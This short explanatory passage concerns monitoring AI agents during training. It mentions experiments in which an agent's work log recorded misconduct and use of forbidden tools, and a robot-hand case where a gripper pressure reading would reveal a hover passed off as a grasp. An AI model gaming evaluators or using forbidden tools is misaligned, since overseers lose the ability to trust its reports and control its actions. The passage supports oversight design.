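In Li and colleagues' experiments, the evidence was unusually explicit because the work log recorded the misconduct in plain words and the documentation listed the forbidden tools. A monitor reading a long record from a real agent would often have to infer both what happened and whether it was allowed. Before training starts, developers also have to decide what to record. For the robot hand, a pressure reading from the gripper would let a monitor tell a grasp from a hover, even if no evaluator looked at the reading.
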